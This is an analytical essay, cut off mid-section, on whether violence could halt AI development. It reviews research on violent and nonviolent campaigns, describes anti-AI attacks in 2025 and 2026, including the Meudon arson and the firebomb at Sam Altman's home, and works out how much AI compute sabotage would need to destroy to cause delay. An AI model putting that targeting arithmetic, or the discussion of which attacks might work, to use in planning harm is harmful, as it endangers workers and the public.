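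Riots in American cities have had mixed results. Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands (2019) compared votes before and after the 1992 Los Angeles riot, in which more than 50 people died, and found that local support for spending on public schools rose. Omar Wasow (2020), in *Agenda Seeding*, found that nonviolent protests by black Americans in the 1960s increased the Democratic vote in nearby counties, while violent protests in 1968 moved white voters towards the Republicans, possibly enough of them to decide that year's presidential election. Riots are usually larger and less deliberate than attacks by a secret cell, so neither study is strong evidence about what such a cell could achieve.

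In most of these cases, governments or voters could give the violent side part of what it wanted, such as land, talks or a larger school budget. Opponents of AI could also win partial concessions, such as a safety rule or a cancelled data centre. But a halt requires every developer to stop, and no single company or government can deliver a useful part of that alone.

### Violent and nonviolent campaigns compared

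The best-known comparison of violent and nonviolent campaigns is *Why Civil Resistance Works* by Stephan and Chenoweth (2008), an article they expanded into a book in 2011. They studied 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 and found that 53% of the nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones.

Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) describes the rules for choosing the campaigns and judging their success. Each had to involve at least 1,000 people and have a "maximalist" goal, meaning it tried to remove a government, expel an occupier or win independence. A campaign succeeded only if it achieved this within a year of its peak. These rules exclude the American civil rights movement because it sought to change laws rather than overthrow the government. India's struggle for independence counts as only a partial success because the British took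 more than a year to leave.

Stephan and Chenoweth give two main reasons for the gap. Nonviolent campaigns attract more people, because taking part is less dangerous and fewer people have moral objections to it. They also make it easier for opponents to change their minds. A soldier is more likely to disobey an order to shoot at unarmed people than at people who are shooting at him, and officials are more willing to bargain with a movement that has not killed their colleagues.

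Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, extended the count to 2019, listing 628 campaigns, of which 565 had ended. The overall gap in success rates between nonviolent and violent campaigns barely changed, but success rates have fallen sharply since 2010.

| Outcome | Nonviolent campaigns | Violent campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Full success, 1900–2019 | 51% | 26% |
| Limited success, 1900–2019 | 16% | 12% |
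| Failure, 1900–2019 | 33% | 61% |
| Full success since 2010 | Under 34% | 8% |

Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 65% of the time in the 1990s, but their success rate has since fallen. Chenoweth thinks this is because the campaigns have changed. The average campaign involved 2.7% of the population at its peak in the 1990s but only 1.3% after 2010, and recent movements rely heavily on street demonstrations and organise fewer strikes. Governments may also have become better at dividing movements and provoking them into violence. The decline gives peaceful campaigners little reason to take up arms, because the success rate of violent campaigns fell even further in proportion.

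Stockholm University's *Nonviolent Movements Not Only Win* (2026) describes a study led by Ilker Kalin that found nonviolent movements also succeed sooner. If that holds for other kinds of campaign, it weakens the argument that people who expect dangerous AI within a few years have no time for peaceful methods.

### How reliable is the nonviolent advantage?

Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, reproduced the original results comparing violent and nonviolent campaigns, but argued that some campaigns may be missing from the data because researchers tend to look where information is easy to find. A peaceful movement that the police broke up in its first month may leave few records, and leaving out such failures would make nonviolence look more effective than it is.

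Anisin (2020), in *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance*, added nineteenth-century campaigns and others that he thought the dataset had missed, which lowered the success rate for nonviolent campaigns to 48%. He also argued that the usual comparison groups many campaigns that included "unarmed violence", such as rioting and throwing stones, with peaceful ones. If some of those campaigns succeeded partly because of the rioting, the comparison overstates how well nonviolence works. But the rioting may also have been a side effect of very large crowds, which help a campaign for other reasons.

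The most severe criticism comes from Crabtree and Holbein (2026), who reanalysed the data behind the 2011 book in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* According to them, some results had been misreported in ways that favoured nonviolence, and modest changes to the statistical model could remove nonviolence's advantage. They concluded that the data give no clear basis for saying that nonviolent campaigns are substantially more effective, although they did not claim that nonviolence backfires. Chenoweth and Stephan released a working paper, *Evidence for the Effectiveness of Nonviolent Resistance is Surprisingly Strong*, in August 2026 (Chenoweth, *Data Projects*), and the dispute is still open.

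Much of the disagreement arises because movements aren't assigned their methods at random. People may protest peacefully because a government is already weak, and take up arms because it has crushed every peaceful protest. If so, the nonviolent campaigns had easier opponents. Chenoweth replies that nonviolent campaigns keep their advantage after adjusting for the type of government, its military strength and how harshly it represses people. Crabtree and Holbein's results suggest that such adjustments are less reassuring than they seem.

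The advantage of nonviolence may also depend on who is protesting. Inkstick's *The Limits of Non Violence Part I* reports research by Devorah Manekin and Tamar Mitts, who found that among movements from dominant ethnic groups, nonviolent ones were roughly 20% more likely to succeed than violent ones. Among ethnic minority movements, the advantage disappeared. Manekin and Mitts argue that people tend to see minority protests as violent even when they are not. A movement may therefore need to be seen as peaceful as well as be peaceful.

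In judging whether violence could stop AI, the record of violent campaigns matters more than how they compare with nonviolent ones. Violent campaigns failed outright 61% of the time, and many of them were armies with territory, foreign weapons and thousands of fighters.

### What experiments can measure

Experiments avoid the problem that movements choose their own methods. Researchers typically give people a news article about a protest, real or invented, randomly assigning each person a peaceful or a violent version, and then ask how much they support the cause. Because the assignment is random, any difference in support larger than chance would produce must come from the article.

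Nima Orazani and colleagues (2021) combined many such experiments in a meta-analysis, a statistical average of studies. They reported results as *d*, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. If people rated their support for a cause from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 20 points, a *d* of 0.25 would mean a difference of five points.

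Nonviolent protest raised support by a *d* of 0.25. For violent protest, *d* was −0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.12. On the 100-point scale, violent protest could plausibly have lowered support by about four points or raised it by about two. The experiments show that peaceful protest usually gains some support and violent protest apparently does not, but they do not show that violence reliably turns people against a cause.

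A five-point difference in an online survey is a modest effect. A murder that leads the news for a month might have a much larger effect than an invented article.

### The radical flank effect

Attacks could also help or harm other people who share the attackers' cause. The radical flank effect is the change in support for a moderate group caused by a more extreme group. It can be positive, if the moderates seem reasonable by comparison, or negative, if the public blames them for what the extremists do.

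Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) ran two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and, in some versions, about a radical group in the same movement. Support for the moderate group rose when the other group used radical tactics, such as property destruction or violence, but not when it only had radical demands. The description of the moderate group was the same throughout, so the increase came from the contrast with the radical group.

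Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) looked for the effect in a real campaign. They surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after a week in November 2022 when Just Stop Oil, a climate group, disrupted the M25 motorway around London. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also came to identify more with Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. Overall support for Friends of the Earth rose from about 50% to 53%. The survey had no comparison group that had missed the news, so something else that week might have caused the rise. The protest was also nonviolent, so the study is poor evidence about arson or shootings.

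*Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?* (Chenoweth and Schock, 2017) examined 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 and found no sign that armed groups fighting at the same time had helped them. Campaigns with an armed group alongside them also tended to attract fewer people, which reduced their chances of success.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Participants in the experiments supported the moderates by choosing a higher number on a screen, whereas supporters in the historical campaigns often had to go out into the street, where the presence of an armed group gave the police a reason to shoot. The experiments also clearly distinguished the moderates from the violent group. Outside a laboratory, a company or government that dislikes the moderates has an incentive to conflate the two.

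### What these studies could miss

Publication bias may cause the published evidence to understate how well violence works. Researchers may not want to write a paper showing that violent protest works, and journals may not want to publish it. This probably happens to some extent, but journals also like surprising results. Leading journals have published findings that violence can work, including Pape's on suicide attacks and Thomas's on civil wars.

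Opinion studies also don't measure intimidation, which can work even if nobody approves of it. Dario Ringach, for example, gave up his research on monkeys because he feared for his family. Fear may even distort the surveys, if people hesitate to condemn a group that might hurt them. The experiments alone therefore can't settle whether violence works. But intimidation has to reach each person whose work matters, and it can bring the victims more protection, as it did for Huntingdon Life Sciences.

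Another weakness of the large comparisons is that they include only campaigns that grew large. Most protest movements never attract 1,000 people, so the 53% success rate greatly overstates the chances of a movement that has just started. The same applies to the "3.5% rule", Chenoweth's finding that governments have almost always given way when at least 3.5% of the population took part in a campaign's largest event. Chenoweth calls it a rule of thumb, and movements in Bahrain and Brunei failed even after reaching 3.5%. In the United States, 3.5% would be nearly 12 million people, Harvard Magazine notes. The figures for violent campaigns have a similar problem, because they leave out plots that the police stop in the first week. The true success rate of people who set out to use political violence is probably well below 26%.

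### From governments to AI developers

AI safety writers often cite these studies to argue against violence, and the studies give that conclusion some support. But they are hard to apply to AI, because a campaign against a government usually faces one opponent who can meet its demands, such as a president who can resign or an occupying army that can withdraw. No single president or chief executive can halt AI development.

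Suppose a violent campaign had an even chance of making each of five leading developers stop, which is far better than the historical record suggests. If each company decided independently, the chance of all five stopping would be 1 in 32. In practice, if one company stopped, its rivals would have more reason to continue, because they could hire its staff and take its customers. Governments could make all five stop through a treaty, but then the campaign would have to persuade or coerce several governments, including at least one that does not answer to voters.

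The studies also measure success at one point, usually within a year of a campaign's peak, whereas a halt to AI development would have to last. The Tamil Tigers held territory for nearly two decades before they lost it. Abrahms could reasonably count that as a success in 2006, but an AI ban that lasted as long would only delay development.

AI is in some ways an easier target than a government. A government loses much less by passing a law on AI than by giving up power, and campaigners in a democracy can also vote, sue and lobby, which these datasets don't cover. The success rates for overthrowing governments may therefore understate what a peaceful movement could achieve.

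Stephan and Chenoweth's point about people changing sides probably applies to AI companies better than their percentages do. An AI company depends on skilled employees, investors and officials, and some of them already worry about what it is building. They could slow it down by resigning, withdrawing money or passing information to regulators. Attacks on their colleagues would make that harder, because anyone who spoke up would seem to be siding with the attackers.

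## Attacks linked to opposition to AI since 2025

Far fewer people have attacked AI targets than there are fighters in those statistics. Since the start of 2025, the attackers have mostly been small anarchist cells in Europe, a few individuals in the United States and a group of about ten people in Montreal. They have cut off electricity, burned a gate, broken windows and frightened people. No AI developer is known to have released a model late because of these attacks.

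In September 2025, the risk-intelligence company RANE reported only sporadic plots and a few low-level attacks on AI infrastructure in *The Coming Violent Backlash Against AI*. In at least five attacks over the next 12 months, the attackers named AI or its data centres as a reason, either directly or in something they left behind. The table lists those five (Meudon, Berlin in January, Indianapolis, San Francisco on 10 April, and Montreal) and some borderline cases. Most of the European entries come from Lubrano's timeline.

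| Date | Target and harm | Responsibility | AI's part in the motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Electricity supply around Cannes; about 160,000 homes affected | Claimed in a statement | Slight; a film festival and local technology factories |
| September 2025 | Electricity supply of a Berlin technology park; tens of thousands of households cut off | Attributed to anarchists | One grievance at most |
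| November 2025 | Arson at the building site of an AI data centre in Meudon, France | Claimed by an anarchist cell | Central, but mainly AI's use in war and surveillance |
| January 2026 | Power cables in Berlin; 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses cut off | Claimed by the Volcano Group | One of two main grievances |
| 3 April 2026 | No attack; arrest in Rome | Suspect accused of preparing terrorism | Part of a rejection of all modern technology |
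| 6 April 2026 | Shots at a councillor's home in Indianapolis; nobody hurt | No court finding | A local data centre |
| 7 April 2026 | Fires at a research building site in Pisa and electrical facilities in central France | Claimed by anarchist cells | One grievance at most; mainly research for war |
| 10 April 2026 | Firebomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive; gate damaged, nobody hurt | One man charged; he denies the charges | Apparently the main motive |
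| 12 April 2026 | Shots at the same home | Two people arrested | Unknown |
| September 2026 | Windows and walls of two AI organisations in Montreal | About ten people, not publicly identified | Apparently the main motive |

### Sabotage in Europe

The cell that claimed responsibility for the Meudon fire accused Equinix, which owns the data centre, of complicity in mass surveillance and genocide. It argued that Equinix works with the military companies that develop AI for border control and the war in Gaza. The fire and the claim of responsibility are documented, but the cell's account of Equinix's business is only an accusation. Meudon is also the only European case in which the attackers chose a site meant for training AI. The site was still being built, so the fire could not have interrupted any training there.

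The Berlin attack in January did much more harm, mostly to people with no connection to AI. Some households had no electricity for several days in midwinter. The Volcano Group said it was acting against the fossil fuel industry and the electricity demand of AI data centres. According to Lubrano, the group has been active since 2011 and has carried out at least 13 attacks, including on railways and power lines. It began more than a decade before the present AI boom, and quite possibly would have attacked something in Berlin that winter even if nobody had been building large AI models. Some of the apparent growth in anti-AI violence probably comes from older campaigns like this one adding AI to their reasons.

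A wave of attacks on Tesla in the spring of 2025 is similar. After a call on anarchist websites, people attacked dealerships in Toulouse, Lyon, Rome, Berlin, Dresden and elsewhere. The anarchists objected to Tesla as a symbol of surveillance and of environmental damage presented as green innovation. Large lawful protests against Elon Musk's role in the US government took place at the same time, so it is hard to tell who attacked what, and why. Tesla develops AI, but that seems to have been a minor reason for the attacks at most.

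In Pisa, attackers targeted a new technology centre for the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna, a university known for its work on robotics. On the same day, other fires damaged electrical facilities near Bourges that supply armaments factories. The cells that claimed these attacks denounced the connection between technology, research and war. A university could have met much of that complaint by giving up military contracts, while continuing to develop AI.

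The 26-year-old man arrested in Rome allegedly took Kaczynski as his model and wanted to destroy modern technological society. He ran an Instagram account called "Nature_Pilled" with more than 200,000 followers. The follower count is weak evidence of how many people agreed with him, since people could follow an account with that name out of an interest in nature. The Italian courts will have to decide whether he was preparing attacks, as he is accused of doing.

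One of the most disruptive attacks on a data centre in this period was unrelated to AI. In September 2025, during protests in Nepal over grievances that included corruption and unemployment, demonstrators set fire to a data centre in Kathmandu and disrupted internet access across the country, according to The Soufan Center (2025), a research group that studies political violence. The group thought data centres might become symbolic targets if people came to blame AI for job losses.

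### Indianapolis and San Francisco

Early on 6 April 2026 someone fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councillor who had recently backed a data centre project. Neither he nor his son was hurt. Abrams (2026), in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*, writes that the only immediate sign of a motive was a note on the doorstep that read "NO DATA CENTERS". The note doesn't show whether its writer feared AI, objected to higher electricity bills or disliked the proposed site. Someone with either of the last two motives might have accepted a data centre in another county.

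Four days later, at about 3.40 am, someone threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It burned the top of a driveway gate and injured nobody. Soon after 5 am, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. In *Criminal Complaint*, the FBI agent Villalobos (2026) alleged that Moreno-Gama had attacked the home, tried to break into the headquarters and threatened to kill anyone inside. She also described a document he was carrying, in which he apparently named other AI executives and investors, discussed human extinction, and wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman.

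Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison. They also charged him with possessing an unregistered firearm, which carries up to ten years, because American law counts firebombs as firearms. They would treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that he meant to change public policy or coerce officials, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). State prosecutors brought eight more charges, including two of attempted murder. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May.

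The prosecution and defense disagree mainly about the suspect's state of mind. At a bail hearing reported in Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*, the prosecutor said the suspect had planned the attack for weeks. The defense replied that he had no criminal record and had begun seeing a psychiatrist in February. The judge accepted that he might be seriously ill but kept him in custody to protect the public.

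The case had not reached trial when he appeared in court on 8 July. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, in which a defendant receives treatment instead of ordinary prosecution. His lawyers were not requesting diversion at the time, though they said he had been acutely psychotic on the night of the attack. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, at which prosecutors have to show only that there is enough evidence for a trial. No verdict in either the state or the federal case had become public by early December 2026.

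AI seems to have been his main grievance, which is unusual. His lawyer told reporters that he had campaigned publicly for peaceful measures against the danger of AI, and she blamed a mental health crisis for what he did (Newsday, 2026). Her account and the prosecution's could both be partly right. His fear of AI may explain why he chose Altman, and illness may help explain why he acted on it when millions of people with the same fear did not.

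It is less clear how he expected the attack to stop AI. OpenAI could have appointed another chief executive, and its rivals would have carried on. In the document, he apparently asked others to join him, which suggests that he hoped to set an example. Nineteenth-century anarchists called this "propaganda of the deed". Nobody has shown that anyone followed him. Two days after the attack, a 25-year-old and a 23-year-old allegedly fired at Altman's house from a car. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* that it was unclear whether they were targeting Altman, so the shooting shouldn't count as an anti-AI attack without better evidence.

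The police have also considered whether Moreno-Gama had help. In June they were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel before the attack to ask for a late checkout (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*), though such a call is weak evidence of a conspiracy.

### The Montreal laboratory

In mid-September 2026 about ten people smashed the windows of a building belonging to Mila, Quebec's AI institute, and sprayed its walls with graffiti opposing data centres. They also vandalised the nearby offices of an AI company. Wilkins reported in *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (2026) that the police had questioned a 25-year-old woman found near the scene and released her without conditions.

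"Ransack" seems too strong a word. The police described damage to windows and walls, and there was no report of lost data, wrecked computers or injured staff. Mila was an odd target for anyone who wanted to stop frontier AI. It is an academic institute that publishes research and trains students, and its founder, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the best-known scientists warning that advanced AI could be catastrophic. The graffiti leave little doubt that the vandals were hostile to AI, but we can't tell from them what the vandals hoped to achieve by attacking Mila.

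### The Zizians and Stop AI

The Zizian case often comes up in discussions of anti-AI violence, although it was not an attack on an AI company. The Zizians were a small group that grew out of the rationalist community around San Francisco, where fear of human extinction from AI is common. Investigators have linked the group to six deaths between 2022 and January 2025: a landlord, the parents of one associate, a US Border Patrol agent and two people from the group. Prosecutors have brought murder charges over some of the deaths.

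The violence linked to the Zizians does not look like an attempt to halt AI, although some of them had strong views about AI, animal rights and the nature of the mind. The landlord had been in a dispute with his tenants, the border agent died after a traffic stop, and the reason for the parents' deaths is still unclear. The case may show something about how an isolated group that expects a catastrophe can become dangerous, but counting it as an anti-AI attack would mean counting every crime by someone who worries about AI.

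The Stop AI case was much closer to a plan to obstruct AI, though no attack is known to have followed. Stop AI is committed to nonviolence, and its members had blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices. In November 2025 one of its founders disappeared. The group said that he had assaulted a member who would not give him access to its money, and that he had renounced nonviolence. It feared he might get a weapon and use it against people working on advanced AI, so it warned the police and the AI companies. OpenAI told its staff in San Francisco to stay inside.

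Former colleagues made these allegations about a man who was not there to answer them. If they were accurate, he had wanted to halt AI and had come to think peaceful protest was too slow. The alarm seems to have disrupted OpenAI for some hours, perhaps as much as the attempted break-in did the following April. His own movement reported him, which it could do only because he had been working in an open campaign with people who knew him.

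### Is the number of attacks rising?

Five attacks in a year are more than RANE knew of in 2025, but too few to establish a trend. If attacks occurred independently at a steady average of four a year, about one year in nine would still have seven or more by chance. Reporters are also now looking for an AI motive, so they are more likely to notice one in a small fire or a broken window. McCabe compares the record so far with how earlier terrorist causes emerged, which is probably a better guide than the count while the numbers are this small.

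A shooting, two sets of fires and a firebomb attack occurred within five days in April 2026. Lubrano thinks it would be misleading to call them a coordinated campaign, and sees separate people converging on similar targets. The dates support his view. According to records described by Maxwell, Moreno-Gama had checked into a San Francisco hotel by 6 April, the day of the Indianapolis shooting, so the shooting can hardly have inspired his trip. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* also cautions that the two American cases do not by themselves make a unified movement.

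Threats may be rising faster than attacks. Clara Broekaert of the Soufan Center, quoted in the Miami Herald, has seen a spike since early 2024 in online threats against infrastructure and the people involved in it, and says the threats increasingly name the officials who approve projects. An April 2026 study from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point likewise found grievances shifting from executives to local officials. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, September 2026) describes both threats to officials and the arrest of residents at public meetings. Threats and arrests should be counted separately, because people can be arrested for refusing to leave a meeting without threatening anyone.

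The number of attacks also depends on how large a part AI must play in the attacker's motive. GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) separates extremists whose ultimate aim is to destroy a technology from those who add technology to an existing cause. Suppose a man who hated Muslims attacked a mosque and also complained about AI in his manifesto. A database could list that as AI-related violence, even though he would still have attacked the mosque if every AI company had closed.

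### Worry about AI and support for violence

Many people dislike or fear AI, but surveys of those feelings do not measure how many would excuse an attack. A Stanford report that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites found that 64% of Americans were nervous about AI in 2025, compared with 52% across all the countries surveyed. The figures come from the polling company Ipsos, which asked people whether they agreed that "products and services using artificial intelligence make me nervous". Someone could agree because a chatbot gave them bad advice.

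GNET also cites a 2026 study that found a "robust association between technological fear and support for political violence" among American adults. The association doesn't show that the fear causes the support, since people who feel that every institution has failed them may both fear technology more and be readier to excuse violence. Expressing support for violence in a survey is also very different from committing it.

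The killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive in New York in December 2024 gives some idea of how the public might react to the murder of an AI executive. Lubrano reports that Moreno-Gama had referred to that killing with approval. In an Emerson College poll later in December 2024, 68% of American voters called the killer's actions unacceptable and 17% called them acceptable, but voters under 30 were almost evenly divided. Health insurers may be a special case, because many Americans have had a claim refused. Still, the poll is a reason not to assume that everyone would condemn an attack on an unpopular company.

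Polls like this can exaggerate support. *Current research overstates American support for political violence* (Sean Westwood and colleagues, 2022) found that vague questions and inattentive respondents had inflated earlier estimates. Almost everyone in its surveys wanted the attacker charged with a crime, even when they sympathised with his side. A useful question about AI companies would therefore describe a particular act, such as setting fire to an executive's home, and ask whether the person who did it should go to prison. Many more people would say they "understand" the anger behind an attack, but that would not show that they support it.

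### The base-rate problem

Almost none of the many people who share the attackers' grievances attack anyone. If 64% of American adults are nervous about AI, that is about 170 million people. By the end of 2025, hundreds of local groups were opposing data centres in 42 states, according to a Data Center Watch report cited by The Soufan Center (2026). Abrams makes the same point about Indianapolis, where many of Gibson's constituents spoke against the project and only one person turned to violence.

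This makes attackers extremely hard to identify in advance. Suppose 20 of those 170 million people were planning an attack, and the police had a test far more accurate than any real one, which identified all 20 and wrongly flagged only 1% of everyone else. The test would flag about 1.7 million people, and only about one in 85,000 of them would be planning an attack.

Moreno-Gama's messages illustrate the difficulty. PauseAI said that he had no role in the group but had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages. Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) reported that none contained an explicit call for violence and that someone had flagged one as ambiguous. Thousands of harmless people must have written something ambiguous about AI. In The National (2026), another terrorism researcher, Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, joined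 Lubrano in warning against treating organised opposition as extremism.

However, a low base rate is little help in predicting the number of future attacks. If the 20 attackers became 200, they would still be fewer than one in 800,000 of the people who are nervous about AI, but there could be ten times as many attacks. Attacks could become more common, though widespread worry about AI doesn't prove that a violent movement is coming.

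### Whether any attack slowed AI

None of these attacks is known to have delayed a model. The firebomb damaged a gate, and the attempt on OpenAI's headquarters ended at the front doors. Neither site housed the computers that train OpenAI's models, and the company kept releasing new models for the rest of the year. Hours after the attack, Altman wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were justified and called for policies to help people through a difficult economic transition, but he did not offer to slow down. He had been calling for regulation for years, so there is little reason to treat his response as a concession to the attacker.

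The attacks had small, temporary effects on laboratories. Mila had to replace windows. The sabotage at the Berlin technology park in September 2025 was more serious. It caused tens of millions of euros in damage, cut off power for days, and probably interrupted research there. But the park houses a wide mix of companies and institutes, none of which is a leading developer of frontier AI, and most of the people who lost electricity were not doing research.

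The Meudon attack is the most likely to have delayed the AI industry as a whole, because the attackers hit a site intended for AI computing. Lubrano reports no lost capacity or change in the opening date, but a fire on a building site can delay work by weeks, and a company might well not disclose it. AI developers also keep much of their training schedules secret, so an outsider would be unlikely to notice if a model came out three days late. The evidence is therefore much stronger against a large, visible delay than against a small, hidden one.

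Intimidation could have effects that take longer to appear. An engineer might turn down a job at OpenAI after reading about the firebomb, or a councillor might vote against a data centre because of what happened to Gibson. The councillor's decision would matter more to a particular project, since a handful of votes can decide a planning application. But a councillor who changes sides may be more afraid of losing an election than of being attacked. In the same month as the Indianapolis shooting, voters in a town of about 12,000 people near St Louis removed all the incumbents on the ballot after the council approved a data centre.

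## How much of AI development a group would have to stop

The attacks since 2025 were too small to have slowed AI much, so they don't show what a larger campaign could do. To delay the best models noticeably, a group would have to stop a very large part of the industry and keep it stopped, mainly because the world's AI computing power more than doubles every year.

### The replacement argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and expects superhuman AI to kill everyone unless a treaty prevents it. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he nonetheless argues that unlawful violence cannot stop AI, because the industry can replace anything a violent group might remove. If the head of Google DeepMind tried to close it, Google would appoint someone else. If Google's founders ended its AI research, the researchers would join other companies.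 If one company collapsed, its rivals would buy the chips it would have used. Land for data centres is plentiful. If a researcher died before making a discovery, somebody else would make a different one a few months later.

He then considers someone who stops 5% of AI research. Preventing one coal-fired power station makes the world slightly less warm, but stopping 5% of AI research does not save 5% of the people. In his words, "We end up 100% dead after slightly more time." The extra time would also be less than 5%, because some research steps must follow one another however many researchers there are.

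This argument was partly tested in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Microsoft offered jobs to him and to any staff who followed, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave before Altman returned within five days. If they had left, OpenAI would have lost most of its staff, but the research would have continued at Microsoft.

Yudkowsky gives no measurements, and his "few months" for each lost discovery is a guess. Some researchers are surely harder to replace than others. The length of the delay also matters. His argument is about whether humanity survives in the end, and someone could accept all of it and still value a year's delay, perhaps because governments could use the year to agree on a treaty.

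### Money and machines

Fitzgerald (2026) calculated in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment between July and September 2026, up 84% on a year earlier. The companies expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. Not all of this is for AI. The quarter's spending comes to about $95 million an hour. The San Diego fire of 2003 did around $50 million of damage, about as much as these companies now spend in half an hour.

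Microsoft cut its spending forecast for the year by $5 billion in October because other firms were late in delivering computing capacity. The postponed spending was a hundred times the damage from the San Diego fire, and the four companies still set a record. The 84% rise also covers a year that included the firebomb at Altman's home and the shooting in Indianapolis, so there is no sign that the attacks frightened these companies into building less.

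Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, measures computing power in "H100-equivalents", named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how many five leading developers were using in December 2025: OpenAI about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These estimates are rough, and DeepMind's true figure could be from 1 million to 2.5 million.

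Together the five used about 6 million. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), this was probably less than half of the world's operating AI compute at the time, and OpenAI's share was 10–15%. The compute the five didn't use went to running smaller developers' models, recommending videos and advertisements, and scientific work.

A developer that lost its computers could try to rent others. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from Musk's company, a competitor. Demand for chips is high, and Epoch AI reports that hourly rental prices rose by about 30% in 2026. But a leading developer can usually outbid a smaller one, so much of the loss would fall on people who were not working at the frontier.

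The machines are also spread over many buildings. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute at 86 sites, an average of about 0.5% each, though the largest sites are several times bigger than that. Ownership is much more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five large companies held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A government could bind all five with one law, but a saboteur would have to reach hundreds of buildings to damage their computers.

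### Rivals and published models

All five of those developers belong to American companies, so stopping them would not stop the Chinese developers or France's Mistral. The Chinese companies have less compute. According to Epoch AI, a large data centre that Huawei equipped with its own chips has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre. But it gives China some capacity that does not depend on American chips.

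Published, or "open-weight", models limit how much a group could undo. Since January 2026 the best of them have been about four months behind the best private models on Epoch AI's general index of ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives longer lags in some fields, including six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven months on a test of visual reasoning. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put the cybersecurity lag at four to seven months.

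If every company with private models had shut down in early December 2026, anyone with suitable hardware could still have run models about as good as the best of the previous May to August. The developers of those models would have kept working, though perhaps more slowly, since some of their speed may come from studying the leading companies. Nobody can withdraw the model files already published, so an attack could undo only a few months of progress.

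### How long a loss would last

A simple model turns lost compute into lost time. Suppose the world's AI compute doubles every *T* months, and a group destroys a share *f* of it in one go. The remainder is 1 − *f* of what there was, and it has to grow back to 1. If that takes *d* months, then (1 − *f*) × 2^(*d*/*T*) = 1, which gives

*d* = *T* × log₂(1/(1 − *f*)).

The delay depends on the share lost and on how fast compute is growing. An older estimate from Epoch AI had total compute growing about 3.3-fold a year, which means doubling every seven months. More recent figures are lower. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the past year's growth in compute capacity at 2.6-fold, a doubling time of almost nine months. Epoch AI also finds that the computing power of chips sold each quarter, which measures new chips rather than the total, has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, a doubling time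 of nine months.

| Share of world AI compute lost | Delay if compute doubles every 7 months | Delay if it doubles every 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 months | 0.7 months |
| 10% | 1.1 months | 1.4 months |
| 25% | 2.9 months | 3.7 months |
| 50% | 7 months | 9 months |
| 90% | 23 months | 30 months |

With the newer figure, losing 5% of the world's AI compute would set the world total back by about 20 days, and losing an average-sized site of the 86 would set it back by about two days. If OpenAI had lost every computer it used at the end of 2025, the total would have fallen back by six to nine weeks, and OpenAI's rivals would have lost no compute.

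To keep the world's AI compute from growing, a group would have to destroy some of it every month for as long as it wanted the delay to last. If compute otherwise doubles every nine months, the group would have to destroy about 7.4% of the world total each month (9.4% if it doubles every seven). The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, counting chips sold but not yet installed, and at the recent rate of growth it would now have nearly 50 million. At that size, 7.4% is more than 3.5 million H100-equivalents, about twice what OpenAI was using a year ago.

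These figures probably overstate the delay, because the formula treats compute as if existing chips produced the new ones. Factories make new chips, and a fire in a data centre does not slow them. Suppose the world has 100 units of compute and loses 50, but factories still deliver the 100 new units due over the next nine months. The world then has 150 units instead of 200. The loss initially put it nine months behind schedule, but it is now less than four months behind, and after another nine months it will be less than two months behind. Keeping total compute from growing would also be harder than the formula implies, because the factories' output keeps rising. After nine months, the group would have to destroy about twice as much each month as at the start.

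### Whether growth would continue

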